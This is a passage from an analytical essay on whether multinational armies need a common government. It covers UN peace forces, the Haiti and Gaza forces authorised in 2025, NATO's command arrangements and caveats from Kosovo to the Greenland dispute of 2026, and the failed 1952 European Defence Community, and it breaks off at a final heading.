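The UN does command some soldiers as peacekeepers, but governments lend them and can take them home. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which usually depends on the host government's consent. The UN sent its first large armed peacekeeping force to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956, to separate Egyptian and Israeli troops. In May 1967 Egypt told the force to leave, Secretary-General U Thant withdrew it, and war broke out within three weeks.

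The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed something much stronger in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). Every country would abolish its armed forces in stages and keep only lightly armed police. A UN Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 full-time soldiers, with a larger reserve, would replace the national forces. The UN would recruit the soldiers as individuals, so no government could call its contingent home, and would limit the share from any one nation. Clark and Sohn also proposed to abolish the veto, weight votes in the General Assembly by population, fund the UN through taxes and set up courts that could try individuals. In effect, they accepted Hamilton's argument that effective enforcement needs a government, and tried to limit that government's role.

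Part of this idea became American policy for a while. In September 1961 President Kennedy presented a plan called *Freedom from War* to the General Assembly. The plan called for disarmament in three stages. A UN peace force would be in place by the end of the second stage and would grow in the third until no state could challenge it. The Soviet Union had just agreed to a joint statement of principles that also included a peace force.

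The Soviet and American governments meant different things by it. The Soviet Union wanted national contingents under the Security Council, where it had a veto, with command divided among Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral states. The United States wanted inspectors to verify the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, which the Soviets called espionage. The talks that opened in Geneva in 1962 soon moved to smaller goals, such as a partial ban on nuclear tests.

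A better compromise on command might not have removed a deeper obstacle. The reward for cheating rises as disarmament goes on. Ten hidden missiles matter little while each side has a thousand, but they could decide a war once everyone else has none. A peace force strong enough to defeat a state that had cheated would also be strong enough to coerce states that hadn't, so each superpower would have had to trust that the other would never control it.

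Later proposals were much more modest. Brian Urquhart, a former senior UN official, called in 1993 for a force of several thousand volunteers who could reach a crisis quickly. Governments preferred a standby list of troops they might agree to lend. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted to expand its mission there. Nineteen governments had troops on standby, but Boutros-Ghali later reported that none agreed to take part.

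Rwanda is probably the best argument for a standing force, but it is weaker than it looks, because such a force would have removed the delay between a decision and the arrival of troops without making the Council decide sooner. Urquhart's volunteers would have gone only where the Council sent them, and in April, with the killing already under way, the Council had voted to cut the mission to about 270 people.

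### Haiti and Gaza

In the autumn of 2025 the Council approved two forces that follow the model of the authorised coalition. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793 (2025)* created the Gang Suppression Force to fight the armed groups that control most of Haiti's capital. *Resolution 2803 (2025)* then approved the International Stabilization Force as part of President Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and the Palestinian group Hamas in Gaza. China and Russia abstained on both votes, according to the United Nations (2025) record of the Haiti vote and Security Council Report's *S/RES/2803* (2025).

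| | Haiti | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Fight gangs, guard key sites, support Haitian police and army | Demilitarise Gaza, help secure borders, protect civilians and aid, train police |
| Strategic direction | Standing Group of seven states, including the United States, Kenya and El Salvador | Board of Peace, chaired by Trump |
| Command | Force Commander, whom the Standing Group selects | "Unified command acceptable to the BoP" (the Board) |
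| Size | Up to 5,500 soldiers and police, plus 50 civilians | No figure in the resolution |
| Support | Voluntary payments for personnel; UN logistics | Voluntary contributions |
| Authorisation ends | 31 March 2027, after an extension | 31 December 2027 |

In both cases a group outside the UN directs the force, and the Council mainly receives reports. The Haiti resolution sets more controls. In it, the Council acted explicitly under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on enforcement, and required a system for investigating abuses by the troops. Resolution 2803 permits "all necessary measures" but does not mention Chapter VII, and the Board must send the Council a written report every six months.

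The force in Haiti replaced a Kenyan-led police mission that was too small and too poorly equipped to keep up with the gangs. In September 2026 the Council extended the force's mandate by six months, with China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining, as they had the year before (Xinhua, *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force*, 2026). By late November the force had about 2,500 people, less than half its authorized maximum.

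The UN-authorised force was also no longer the only large foreign force in Haiti. On 18 October gang members ambushed an armoured vehicle and seized four Salvadoran aviation technicians serving with the UN-authorised force. According to *El Salvador's Troops Are Fighting Haiti's Gangs. Who Is Protecting Civilians?* (2026), President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador sent a hundred special forces soldiers within days and then announced a deployment of more than two thousand. Trump told Bukele to "do what you have to do".

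Widlore Mérancourt described the result in a Washington Post article that John Carroll (2026) reposted as *El Salvador’s Bukele Exports Gang Fight to Haiti*. About 2,500 Salvadorans were operating under their own government's control, while a Salvadoran helicopter unit of around 125 stayed with the UN-authorised force. When gangs attacked a base held by Chadian troops, the authorised force asked the Salvadorans for a drone to find the source of the fire. The Salvadorans sent attack helicopters instead, and the helicopters' rounds landed some 200 yards from the force's personnel. The Spanish-speaking crews and the Arabic-speaking soldiers on the ground had no communication with each other. The next day Salvadoran troops demanded entry to the base, which led to an armed standoff.

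Those details come from unnamed officials, several of them at the UN, who have reasons to dislike a rival force. Bukele's lobbyist in Washington told Mérancourt that the helicopters had rescued the Chadians, and many Haitians have welcomed the Salvadorans' more aggressive tactics. But El Salvador belongs to the Standing Group, which directs the authorised force at the strategic level, and it still found it easier to run a separate war than to send its extra troops through the common command.

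The Council has little control over the second force. Haiti's ministers approved the Salvadoran mission in November, and a government can invite foreign troops without the Council's permission. If the Council let its mandate lapse, only the force it authorised would have to leave. The UN may have a little more influence through supplies. Its support office in Haiti helped the Salvadorans at first, then told them that its arrangements covered only the authorised force.

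The Gaza force was far slower to deploy. More than a year after the vote, disputes over Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal were still holding up its first contingent. Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had signed agreements to contribute troops. The commander, American general Jasper Jeffers, expected up to 500 people to start in Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli military control.

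Jeffers called the force US-led, but the United States had earlier said that no American troops would enter Gaza, and it was unclear what part they would play in the first deployment (Slayton, 2026, *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says*). A state can evidently lead an authorised coalition while leaving most of the physical risk to smaller contributors.

Israel has no vote in the Security Council, and Resolution 2803 calls only for "close consultation and cooperation" with Israel and Egypt. But Israeli troops hold roughly 60 per cent of Gaza, and the force could not go in until Israel's security cabinet approved a pilot deployment on 29 November. Israel's foreign ministry described disarming Hamas as the force's sole mission. Cornwell (2026) notes in *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* that this is narrower than the Council's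 mandate. The United States could veto any attempt to end that mandate early, and China or Russia could veto an extension beyond 2027, but neither veto can get troops into Gaza or settle which of the Council's tasks they will carry out.

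## How does NATO combine one command with many sovereign governments?

NATO has permanent headquarters, standing defence plans and one supreme commander, so its members' troops can work together far better than the separate forces in Haiti. But each government still decides whether to contribute troops for each operation.

### The treaty and the Council

According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, American negotiators worded Article 5 carefully so that a European ally's aggression could not draw the United States into a war and the United States would not have to defend Europe's colonies. Article 6 of NATO's treaty limits the promise to attacks on the allies' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and forces, ships and aircraft in those areas or the Mediterranean. The Falkland Islands are outside these areas, so the treaty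 did not require Britain's allies to help when Argentina invaded the islands in 1982.

The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NATO surveillance planes helped to patrol American skies, but the United States ran its first campaign in Afghanistan outside the NATO command and chose which allies took part. So a state under attack can decline its allies' help, or at least decline to put its response under their collective control.

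Article 9 sets up the North Atlantic Council, on which every ally has a seat, but contains no voting rule. In practice the Council decides by consensus. The secretary-general often circulates a draft with a deadline, and if no government objects in time, the draft becomes the alliance's decision. A government that dislikes a plan can stay silent and let it pass, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain, but in NATO any of the thirty-two members can block a decision.

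In early 2003, with an American invasion of Iraq approaching, France, Germany and Belgium refused to let NATO start planning for the defence of Turkey, because they thought doing so would mean treating the war as inevitable. The other allies took the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France did not then sit. Germany and Belgium gave way, which allowed the committee to decide by consensus without France.

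France was not on that committee because President Charles de Gaulle had pulled French forces out of NATO's command in 1966 and told NATO to move its headquarters out of the country. France stayed in the treaty and on the Council, and rejoined the command structure in 2009. No ally has left the alliance altogether.

### What the supreme commander can order

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe has always been an American officer, who normally also heads US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. General Alexus Grynkewich now holds both posts, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). The general answers to the North Atlantic Council in the first post and to the US defence secretary and president in the second. This arrangement reassures Europeans that American forces would join any war from the start,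 and it spares Washington from putting those forces under a foreign general.

Under a unified command, one commander directs forces that several states have lent for a task. NATO distinguishes several levels of authority over such forces. The table illustrates them using an infantry battalion.

| Level | What the holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Everything, including discipline, promotion and recall | Bring the battalion home |
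| Operational command | Give the unit new missions, reassign it or split it up | Send its engineers to another province |
| Operational control | Direct the unit for a stated task, time or place, usually without splitting it up | Move the whole battalion to another town in the agreed province |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks within a mission that a higher commander has set | Order a patrol for Tuesday night |
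| Tactical control | Direct local movements | Tell a column which road to take |

Governments never give NATO full command of their troops. They hand over a lower level of command, usually operational control, through a formal transfer of authority that specifies the units and the date. They can also attach national caveats, which limit how the commander may use their troops. A senior officer from each country typically stays near the headquarters and can refuse any order that breaks these limits, which is called showing a "red card".

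Governments' commitments of forces are just as provisional. Under the NATO Force Model, governments state which forces they would provide during the first six months of a conflict. On 3 June 2026 the United States signalled that in a crisis it would no longer supply refuelling planes, dozens of fighter jets, or an aircraft carrier and its support ships, according to ABC News' *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans* (2026). The United States needed neither a treaty amendment nor the Council's approval to make this change.

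Grynkewich then began planning how to defend Europe without those forces. The Straits Times reports that in September he also gave the Pentagon a set of scenarios for its review of American troops in Europe. An officer who serves both NATO and the United States can pass each side's concerns on to the other, but the allies have no comparable access to the American side of his job.

### Kosovo in 1999

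In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Although the Security Council had not authorised the war, the North Atlantic Council had given NATO's secretary-general, Javier Solana, the authority to start the strikes. Several governments expected Belgrade to give in within days, but the bombing lasted seventy-eight days.

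The allies had agreed to go to war over Kosovo but not on what to bomb. The American, British and French governments reviewed the more sensitive targets. France blocked strikes on some targets in Montenegro, Yugoslavia's smaller republic, and on bridges in Belgrade, while Britain claimed a say over the targets of American bombers flying from British bases. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth reports in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001) that the Dutch government objected to bombing one of President Slobodan Milošević's residences because it contained a Rembrandt. American stealth aircraft and cruise missiles flew on separate orders that the other allies did not see.

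NATO's treaty gives no ally a veto over individual targets, but allies could veto them during the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia because the commander, General Wesley Clark, needed their airfields and continued consent. Clark's air commander, Michael Short, thought the gradual campaign was a mistake and wanted to hit Belgrade hard from the first night. Short may have been right about how to shorten the war, but a harsher start might have led allies such as Greece, where most people opposed the bombing, to withdraw their permission to continue.

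Two days after the bombing ended, about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, ahead of NATO's ground force. Clark wanted to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. Mike Jackson, the British general in charge of the ground force, refused, telling Clark that he would not start a third world war for him. The British government backed Jackson, and the US government did not insist. Meanwhile, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept Russian transport planes out of their airspace, and the two sides negotiated.

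Jackson was Clark's subordinate in NATO's chain of command, but Britain had kept full command of its own troops and officers, so Clark had little power to enforce an order that London opposed. Britain's veto may have prevented a fight between soldiers of nuclear-armed states, which suggests that national vetoes can be useful, but a government could use the same power to stop a necessary order.

### Afghanistan and Libya

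NATO took over the international force in Afghanistan in 2003. At its peak the force had about 130,000 troops from some fifty countries. NATO officials at various times counted between fifty and eighty caveats, which are restrictions that governments place on the use of their troops. Some governments also had undeclared restrictions, so a commander might learn of one only when a unit refused an order.

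Suppose a commander has ten battalions. Four are not allowed to leave their province, and two others are not allowed to fight at night. That leaves only four for a night operation in another province, and in a real operation some of those would already be busy.

David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman's *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014) finds that the way each country makes decisions explains better than public opinion why some governments restricted their troops so much more than others. The war was unpopular both in countries with tight limits and in countries with loose ones. Where a president or the leader of a single governing party decides, the limits depend heavily on that person. France, for example, loosened its limits after Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac in 2007. In coalition governments, the parties have to bargain over a deployment, and the most reluctant one can demand limits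 in return for its support. Coalitions therefore tended to set tighter limits, though less so when they leaned to the right, as Denmark's did.

German troops in Afghanistan stayed mostly in the quieter north, and until 2009 their rules of engagement allowed lethal force only in narrow circumstances. Danish troops fought in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces. Denmark lost more than forty soldiers from a population of about five and a half million, and Germany lost about sixty from more than eighty million.

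Auerswald and Saideman also show that written caveats are only one way to control troops from home. A government can choose a cautious commander, withhold the helicopters needed for risky missions, or require officers to call home before an attack. Canadian officers had to consult Ottawa about many operations in the early years but later had much more freedom. If NATO banned caveats, governments could restrict their troops in these other ways or send none. Restricted troops are still useful to NATO, since a battalion that can only guard the north allows another to go south.

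Most NATO allies approved the 2011 war in Libya but did not fight in it. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. Germany, then a member of the Council, abstained but did not stop NATO from taking command at the end of the month. Fewer than half of the twenty-eight allies took part, and eight flew strike missions: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States.

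Germany also withdrew its crew members from NATO's airborne radar planes over the Mediterranean. Allies own these planes in common, which is rare for NATO equipment, and the crews are mixed, but each government could still order its own people off the aircraft.

In June 2011 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that many of the allies absent from NATO's Libya campaign had stayed away because they lacked the means, whatever they thought of the mission. After eleven weeks against a poorly armed opponent, some of the allies that were fighting had begun to run short of munitions. European pilots dropped most of the bombs, but the United States supplied most of the refuelling and much of the surveillance. A Canadian general, Charles Bouchard, commanded the operation, which shows that a NATO campaign does not need an American commander, but this one probably could not have run without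 American aircraft.

### Nuclear weapons

The usual compromise is for a government to lend its forces but keep the right to veto how they are used. This does not work well for nuclear missiles, because a government cannot recall a launched missile the way it can recall a battalion after a week.

West Germany joined NATO in 1955, after a plan for a European army failed. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, mainly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence so that it would not seek nuclear weapons of its own. The force would consist of twenty-five surface ships, each carrying eight nuclear missiles. Several NATO countries would own the fleet together, and sailors from at least three of them would serve on each ship. From 1964 an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed with a mixed crew to test the idea, and the sailors got along well enough.

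Mixed crews could stop one country from seizing a ship, but they did not settle who could order a launch. Under the American plan, Washington would have kept a veto, and other major participants expected one too. If five governments each had a veto, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving a launch, the chance that all five would approve would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Governments facing the same attack would not decide independently, so the real figure might be much higher. Still, each extra veto can only make a launch less likely, and an enemy might take that into account.

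Europeans who doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs might have found the force more credible without an American veto. But European governments could then have started a nuclear war with missiles that the United States had supplied, and Congress was very unlikely to accept that. With a veto, Europeans would have paid for a fleet that still needed American permission to fire its missiles. France opposed the plan, Britain offered an alternative, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pushing for the plan in December 1964.

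NATO settled for consultation and a different kind of sharing. Since 1966 allied defence ministers have discussed nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, from which France stays out. The United States also keeps bombs at air bases in Europe, about a hundred by most outside estimates, and generally thought to be in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. A host country's aircraft could drop one only after a series of steps:

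1. The allies consult, if time and circumstances allow, and the Nuclear Planning Group gives political approval.
2. The US president authorises the use of the bomb.
3. The American unit guarding it unlocks it and releases it to the host country's air force.
4. The host government orders its own pilot to fly the mission.

The US president and the host government can each stop the mission, but the United States has other aircraft and missiles it can use if the host refuses. The host's aircraft has no usable bomb unless the president agrees.

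Many states outside NATO argue that its nuclear sharing breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive control over them. The United States has answered that the host country does not receive control in peacetime, and that the treaty would no longer apply once a general war had begun. This answer is easier to defend on the treaty's wording than on its purpose, because the host's pilots train in peacetime to use the weapons if control passes to them.

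NATO allies share the planning, the bases and some of the political risk of using US nuclear weapons in Europe, but only the US government can authorize their use. The United States does not intend to withdraw these weapons, according to ABC News, even as it cuts the conventional forces it would send in a crisis.

### Why has NATO lasted?

One explanation is that NATO's members have similar institutions and values, so they trust one another enough to share plans and commanders. In a 2001 volume with Mihalka, Cohen argues that members of a lasting security system must share basic liberal democratic values. Mihalka blames the failure of the League of Nations largely on the mix of liberal democracies, fascists and communists among its members, but thinks states without common values can still cooperate.

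NATO's history fits Mihalka's view better. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance, and a military junta ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974 without losing its seat. Common values may have made cooperation easier, but the allies did not always insist on them.

The other explanation is that the United States provides most of the power and wants the alliance to continue. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, predicted in 1993 that NATO would not survive many years without the Soviet threat. When it did, Waltz argued that the United States had kept it going to maintain its influence in Europe. The United States supplied roughly 70 per cent of the aircraft in the Kosovo campaign, which fits this explanation. But a dominant supplier cannot be the whole explanation, because the Warsaw Pact also had one and dissolved in 1991.

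The last two years have tested both explanations. President Trump has said that the United States should control Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and has at times refused to rule out military or economic force to get it. The threats peaked in January 2026 (Jacobsen and Gronholt-Pedersen, *Denmark says NATO shares responsibility for Arctic security under Greenland deal*, 2026). Global Rift's *Greenland Said Yes to America. The Arctic Contest Is Just Beginning* (2026) describes European troops flying to the island to deter the United States, their NATO ally.

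Greenland lies within the area that Article 6 covers, and Article 5 does not require the attacker to come from outside the alliance. In Article 1 the allies also promise to settle their disputes peacefully. But if the United States had attacked Greenland, it could have blocked any decision in the Council. The supreme commander was an American general, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. NATO as an organisation could hardly have defended Denmark, but the individual allies could have, because Article 5 commits each of them to take the action it thinks necessary, "individually and in concert". American negotiators chose that wording to protect their own freedom of action, and it would also have left the Europeans free to act without the United States.

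Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed an agreement in September. The agreement lets the United States set up new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig and expand its base at Pituffik, but Greenland stays under Danish sovereignty. Denmark's parliament approved the deal by 109 votes to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

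The Greenland military agreement has no expiry date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent (Percival, 2026, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*). If Greenland becomes independent, Denmark and Greenland must ensure that the new state commits to staying in NATO. Every existing ally can leave on a year's notice, so an independent Greenland would start with less freedom to leave than Denmark has now.

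*Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO* (2026), an Associated Press analysis in Eye on the Arctic, argues that the United States already had wide military access under a 1951 agreement and could probably have got the rest by asking politely. If so, the threats achieved little and lost the United States a lot of trust. Denmark's foreign minister said that the deal removed all uncertainty over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*, 2026).

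The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 caused a second quarrel. Some allies refused to open their air bases for American strikes or to send forces to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump’s Iran grudge hangs over NATO summit* (2026). Article 5 did not require them to do either, since the United States was not answering an armed attack in the treaty area. The wording that left European allies free to stay out came from American drafters who had worried in 1949 about being pulled into a European war.

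Washington could not make the allies join the war, but it could penalize those that refused. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called allies "shameful" and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe (CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies* (2026)). *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* (Stewart, 2026) reports that allies feared the review would punish countries that had not supported the war. At July's summit Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain (Global News' *Trump declares end to Iran ceasefire* (2026)).

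Allies had feared that the punishment would be a cut of up to 25,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, but by mid-November they expected a cut of about 5,000. In the Bloomberg article that The Straits Times carried, people familiar with the review said the Pentagon had noticed how much it relied on European bases to fight in the Middle East. Higher European defence spending also helped. Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US".

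A cut of 5,000 would leave about 75,000 troops. Congress has barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 without consulting allies and analysing the risks. The administration could argue that its review meets those conditions because it includes allies' comments and a risk assessment by Grynkewich. Trump makes the final decision.

On balance, the events of 2026 support the explanation from power, though the Americans also need something from the Europeans. Common values did not stop the strongest ally from threatening a weaker one, and the strongest could block any protection the alliance's institutions offered. But the Europeans stayed and raised their spending, and some sent troops to Greenland, which suggests that they value the alliance for more than American protection. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) proposes a more European alliance,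 partly to strengthen confidence in solidarity with Denmark.

NATO's force in Kosovo suggests what a less American operation could look like. In June 2026 Italy had 907 people there and the United States 590, out of thirty-one contributing nations, according to ABC News. But peacekeeping in a fairly calm province needs no aircraft carriers and few refuelling planes. The institutional explanation will look much stronger if European governments can replace what Washington has withdrawn from the defence plans and still place the replacements under the common command. Grynkewich thinks other allies largely have the missing capabilities or soon will, though much of the equipment is in short supply in Europe.

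## Does a common army need a common government?

NATO members keep separate armies. In 1952, six West European governments signed a treaty to merge their armies, and they planned to have the common army running before they had a common government to direct it.

### How to arm West Germany

North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 made Western governments fear a similar attack in Europe, where Soviet forces greatly outnumbered theirs. In September the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, offered to send more troops and a commander if the allies accepted West German soldiers. West Germany was still under Allied occupation and had no army. French politicians could hardly turn down American protection, but German armies had invaded their country three times since 1870.

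René Pleven, the French prime minister, proposed a solution in October 1950. Under the Pleven Plan, a European defence minister would run a European army, in which West Germans would serve in the smallest possible units alongside soldiers from other countries. France and the other members would contribute some of their forces and keep the rest, but West Germany would have no army of its own.

Many American officers doubted that small mixed units could fight, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted equal treatment. The negotiators therefore let national units grow to about the size of a division and ruled out discrimination among the members. Under equal rules, a ban on a German national army had to apply to every member, so France could stop West Germany from having its own army only by giving up most of the French army in Europe.

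### What the six would have merged

Article 9 of the European Defence Community treaty, in the US Senate's English text, bars members from keeping national armed forces. The exceptions include troops for overseas territories, police, and a bodyguard for the head of state. All other troops would have worn a common uniform and obeyed European officers of any nationality.

An infantry unit of 13,000 men, or 15,600 in wartime, would have come from a single country. Army corps would have combined units from different countries under a mixed staff. The units would have depended on the corps for most of their supplies, so a government that pulled its unit out would have had trouble using it alone.

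The Commissariat, the Community's nine-member executive, would have trained the troops and bought their weapons. Its members would not have been allowed to take instructions from any government. But the member states' ministers, meeting as a Council, would have made most of the biggest decisions.

| Decision | Who would have taken it | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget and each state's share | Council | Unanimous |
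| How to divide up the budget | Council | Two-thirds |
| Changes to the size and structure of the forces | Council | Unanimous |
| Where to station troops | Commissariat, on the NATO commander's recommendations | Two-thirds of the Council, if the host state appealed |
| Who may make weapons | Commissariat, by licence | Unanimous Council for the most sensitive weapons in exposed areas |
| Mobilisation | Each member state | None |
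| Command in wartime | NATO's supreme commander | None |

The two-thirds rule took account of the men and money each state supplied. On the treaty's starting figures, the other five members could have outvoted France, but France and Italy together could have blocked a decision. Any one government could have vetoed the budget total. If one did, the Commissariat could have kept spending at the previous year's rate for only three months.

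The Community's court could have fined a firm that made weapons without a licence up to fifty times the weapons' value. If a government broke the treaty, the Commissariat could have taken it to the same court, but the treaty's articles set no penalty for a government that ignored the judgment. Hamilton saw the same weakness in leagues of states. Still, a government with few troops left at home would have found it harder to defy the court.

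The six states would have pooled the supply of forces far more fully than the decision to use them. An attack on one member counted as an attack on all, but no article specifies which body would decide whether an attack had happened. Article 75 leaves mobilisation to the member states "without prejudice to the final organization" that was to follow, so the drafters evidently saw this arrangement as temporary.

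The six could postpone the question because NATO already had a commander. In wartime the European army would have fought under an officer who answered to NATO's governments, which did not yet include West Germany's. West German ministers would have had a say through joint meetings of the two organisations' councils. If NATO's treaty had ended before theirs, the six would have had to agree on a new commander among themselves.

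### The government that was supposed to follow

The Community's Assembly was to start as the Coal and Steel Community's assembly with a few extra delegates. It could have dismissed the Commissariat by a two-thirds vote, but it could not have raised the budget. Article 38 required it to study a replacement for itself, "elected on a democratic basis". The permanent organisation was to fit into a later federal or confederal structure with a separation of powers and a two-chamber parliament.

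Italian prime minister Alcide De Gasperi had pushed for this article, partly under the influence of the federalist Altiero Spinelli. Il Sole 24 Ore's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community* calls their role in the negotiations decisive. De Gasperi thought common administrations without a political authority above them would look lifeless to the citizens who had to pay for them and serve in them.

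Without waiting for ratification, the six foreign ministers asked the enlarged Coal and Steel assembly in September 1952 to start work. It finished the *Draft Treaty embodying the Statute of the European Community* in March 1953. The treaty proposed a European parliament with one chamber elected by voters and the other chosen by national parliaments. A European executive would have answered to this parliament. The new body, usually called the European Political Community, would have absorbed the army and the coal and steel institutions. It would also have worked towards a common market and made the European human rights convention part of its law.

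The people who designed the common army thought it should end up under an elected authority, but they didn't make the army wait for one. Under Article 8, the original institutions would have stayed in place until something replaced them, so the Commissariat would have carried on even if the governments had never agreed on a political union. The governments discussed the draft for the next year and a half and adopted none of it.

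### The French vote

West Germany and the three Benelux states had ratified the army treaty by the spring of 1954, while Italy was waiting for France. French prime ministers had put off a vote for two years because they doubted they had a majority. In August Pierre Mendès France asked the other five for changes that would have given every member a veto for eight years and mixed only the troops stationed in West Germany. The four states that had ratified rejected the changes and made a counterproposal, as the lawyer Robert Schütze recounts in Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026).

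On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to end the discussion without debating the treaty itself. Communists and the followers of Charles de Gaulle, who agreed on little else, supplied about half of the 319 votes. Fifty-three Socialists also voted for the motion, against their leaders' instructions.

De Gaulle's followers opposed dissolving the French army into a European one, and many on the left opposed putting Germans back in uniform. Schütze adds that the European army's dependence on NATO counted against it. Stalin had died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July, so the Soviet threat looked less urgent than it had when Pleven made his proposal.

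The war in Indochina had also tied down many of France's professional soldiers, and some deputies feared that the German contingent would outweigh the French one in Europe. Under Article 13, France could have withdrawn troops for an emergency overseas only if NATO's commander agreed. But the war had ended in July 1954, so it explains the two years of delay better than it explains the vote.

If the treaty failed because it lacked a political union, adding one should have won votes. It might have won over some Socialists, whose party had asked for democratic control of the army, and twenty-eight changed votes would have defeated the motion. But De Gaulle's followers disliked the treaty because it took too much power from France, and an elected European government would have taken more. Some deputies who could accept a common army might have turned against the treaty too.

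Four parliaments had also approved the army without the political union, but their countries had less to lose. West Germany had no army to give up, and the Allies had tied the end of the occupation to the treaty. The Benelux armies were small. France was being asked to merge a large army that it was still using overseas.

### What France accepted instead

The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, quickly put together an alternative. West Germany would join NATO with a national army and would also join Britain, France and the others in the Western European Union, a looser body that monitored arms levels. Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

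On 30 December 1954 the same French Assembly approved West German rearmament by 287 votes to 260. The new plan gave West Germany a national army, which the Pleven Plan had been designed to prevent, so fear of German soldiers cannot have been the whole reason for the August vote. The British promise made that army less alarming, and many deputies expected Washington and London to arm West Germany whatever France did. But the most obvious difference between the two plans is that France kept its own army under the second. I therefore think sovereignty is the best single explanation for the August vote, and the lack of a European government is a fairly weak one.

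### What the European Union can do now

The European Union has far more of a common government than the six had in 1954, including an elected parliament and a powerful court, but it has no army. White describes it as an economic power that tries to enforce the law through sanctions.

Under Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, if one member suffers armed aggression on its territory, the others owe it "aid and assistance by all the means in their power". This is close to the promise in the 1952 European Defence Community treaty, without the word "military", and its wording is stronger than NATO's. But the duty falls on each government separately, and the article makes allowances for neutral members and for NATO commitments. When France invoked it after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, it had to work out with each government what help it would get.

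Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said in February 2026 that the EU must "spell out" what the article means, according to MIA's *Von der Leyen* (2026). The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, called for bringing the clause "to life". She said in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Munich Security Conference 2026* that faster decisions might require a qualified majority instead of unanimity, and that this would need no treaty change.

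That is hard to reconcile with the treaty's rules on military operations. Launching an operation requires unanimity, and the provisions that let governments switch to majority voting in foreign policy exclude decisions with military or defence implications. A majority can set up a smaller group for closer defence cooperation, but the group then decides nearly everything unanimously.

The EU's experience with shared troops is not encouraging either. From 2007 it kept battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on call, but governments never agreed to send one anywhere, partly because the countries whose turn it was to supply the troops would have paid most of the cost.

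### New plans for a European force

In January 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, suggested a standing European force of 100,000 soldiers. In September von der Leyen proposed three more modest steps, which the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists:

- an emergency protocol, under which any member could call all the others together to plan a response
- a European Security Council that would work with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine
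- a fund for air defence, refuelling planes, transport and similar equipment

*Von der Leyen Proposes a European Article 4 and a Security Council* (Großwald, 2026) notes that none of the three proposals has a date or a legal basis. The protocol would oblige governments to meet but not to send anyone. The fund might matter more, since European forces still depend on the United States for much of this equipment.

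In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, Fix and Fiott (2026) compare three ways to organise Europe's defence as the United States pulls back: a more European NATO, a defence union inside the EU, and a coalition of willing states that would include Ukraine. They think the EU option would make most sense if American forces left almost entirely. A coalition could avoid the vetoes of reluctant governments, but it would lack central planning and a settled way of making decisions, which could be a serious weakness in a crisis. They expect some mixture of the three.

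The European Parliament's 2023 proposal comes closest to joining a common force to a common government. The EU would command its own permanent military units, and member states would keep their national armies. Ministers would decide by qualified majority, with the Parliament's consent. In Verfassungsblog's *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (2026), Schütze prefers this plan because it provides for democratic control and doesn't depend on NATO. But the plan would require changing the EU treaties, which any of the twenty-seven members could block.

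### Can the 1952 treaty be revived?

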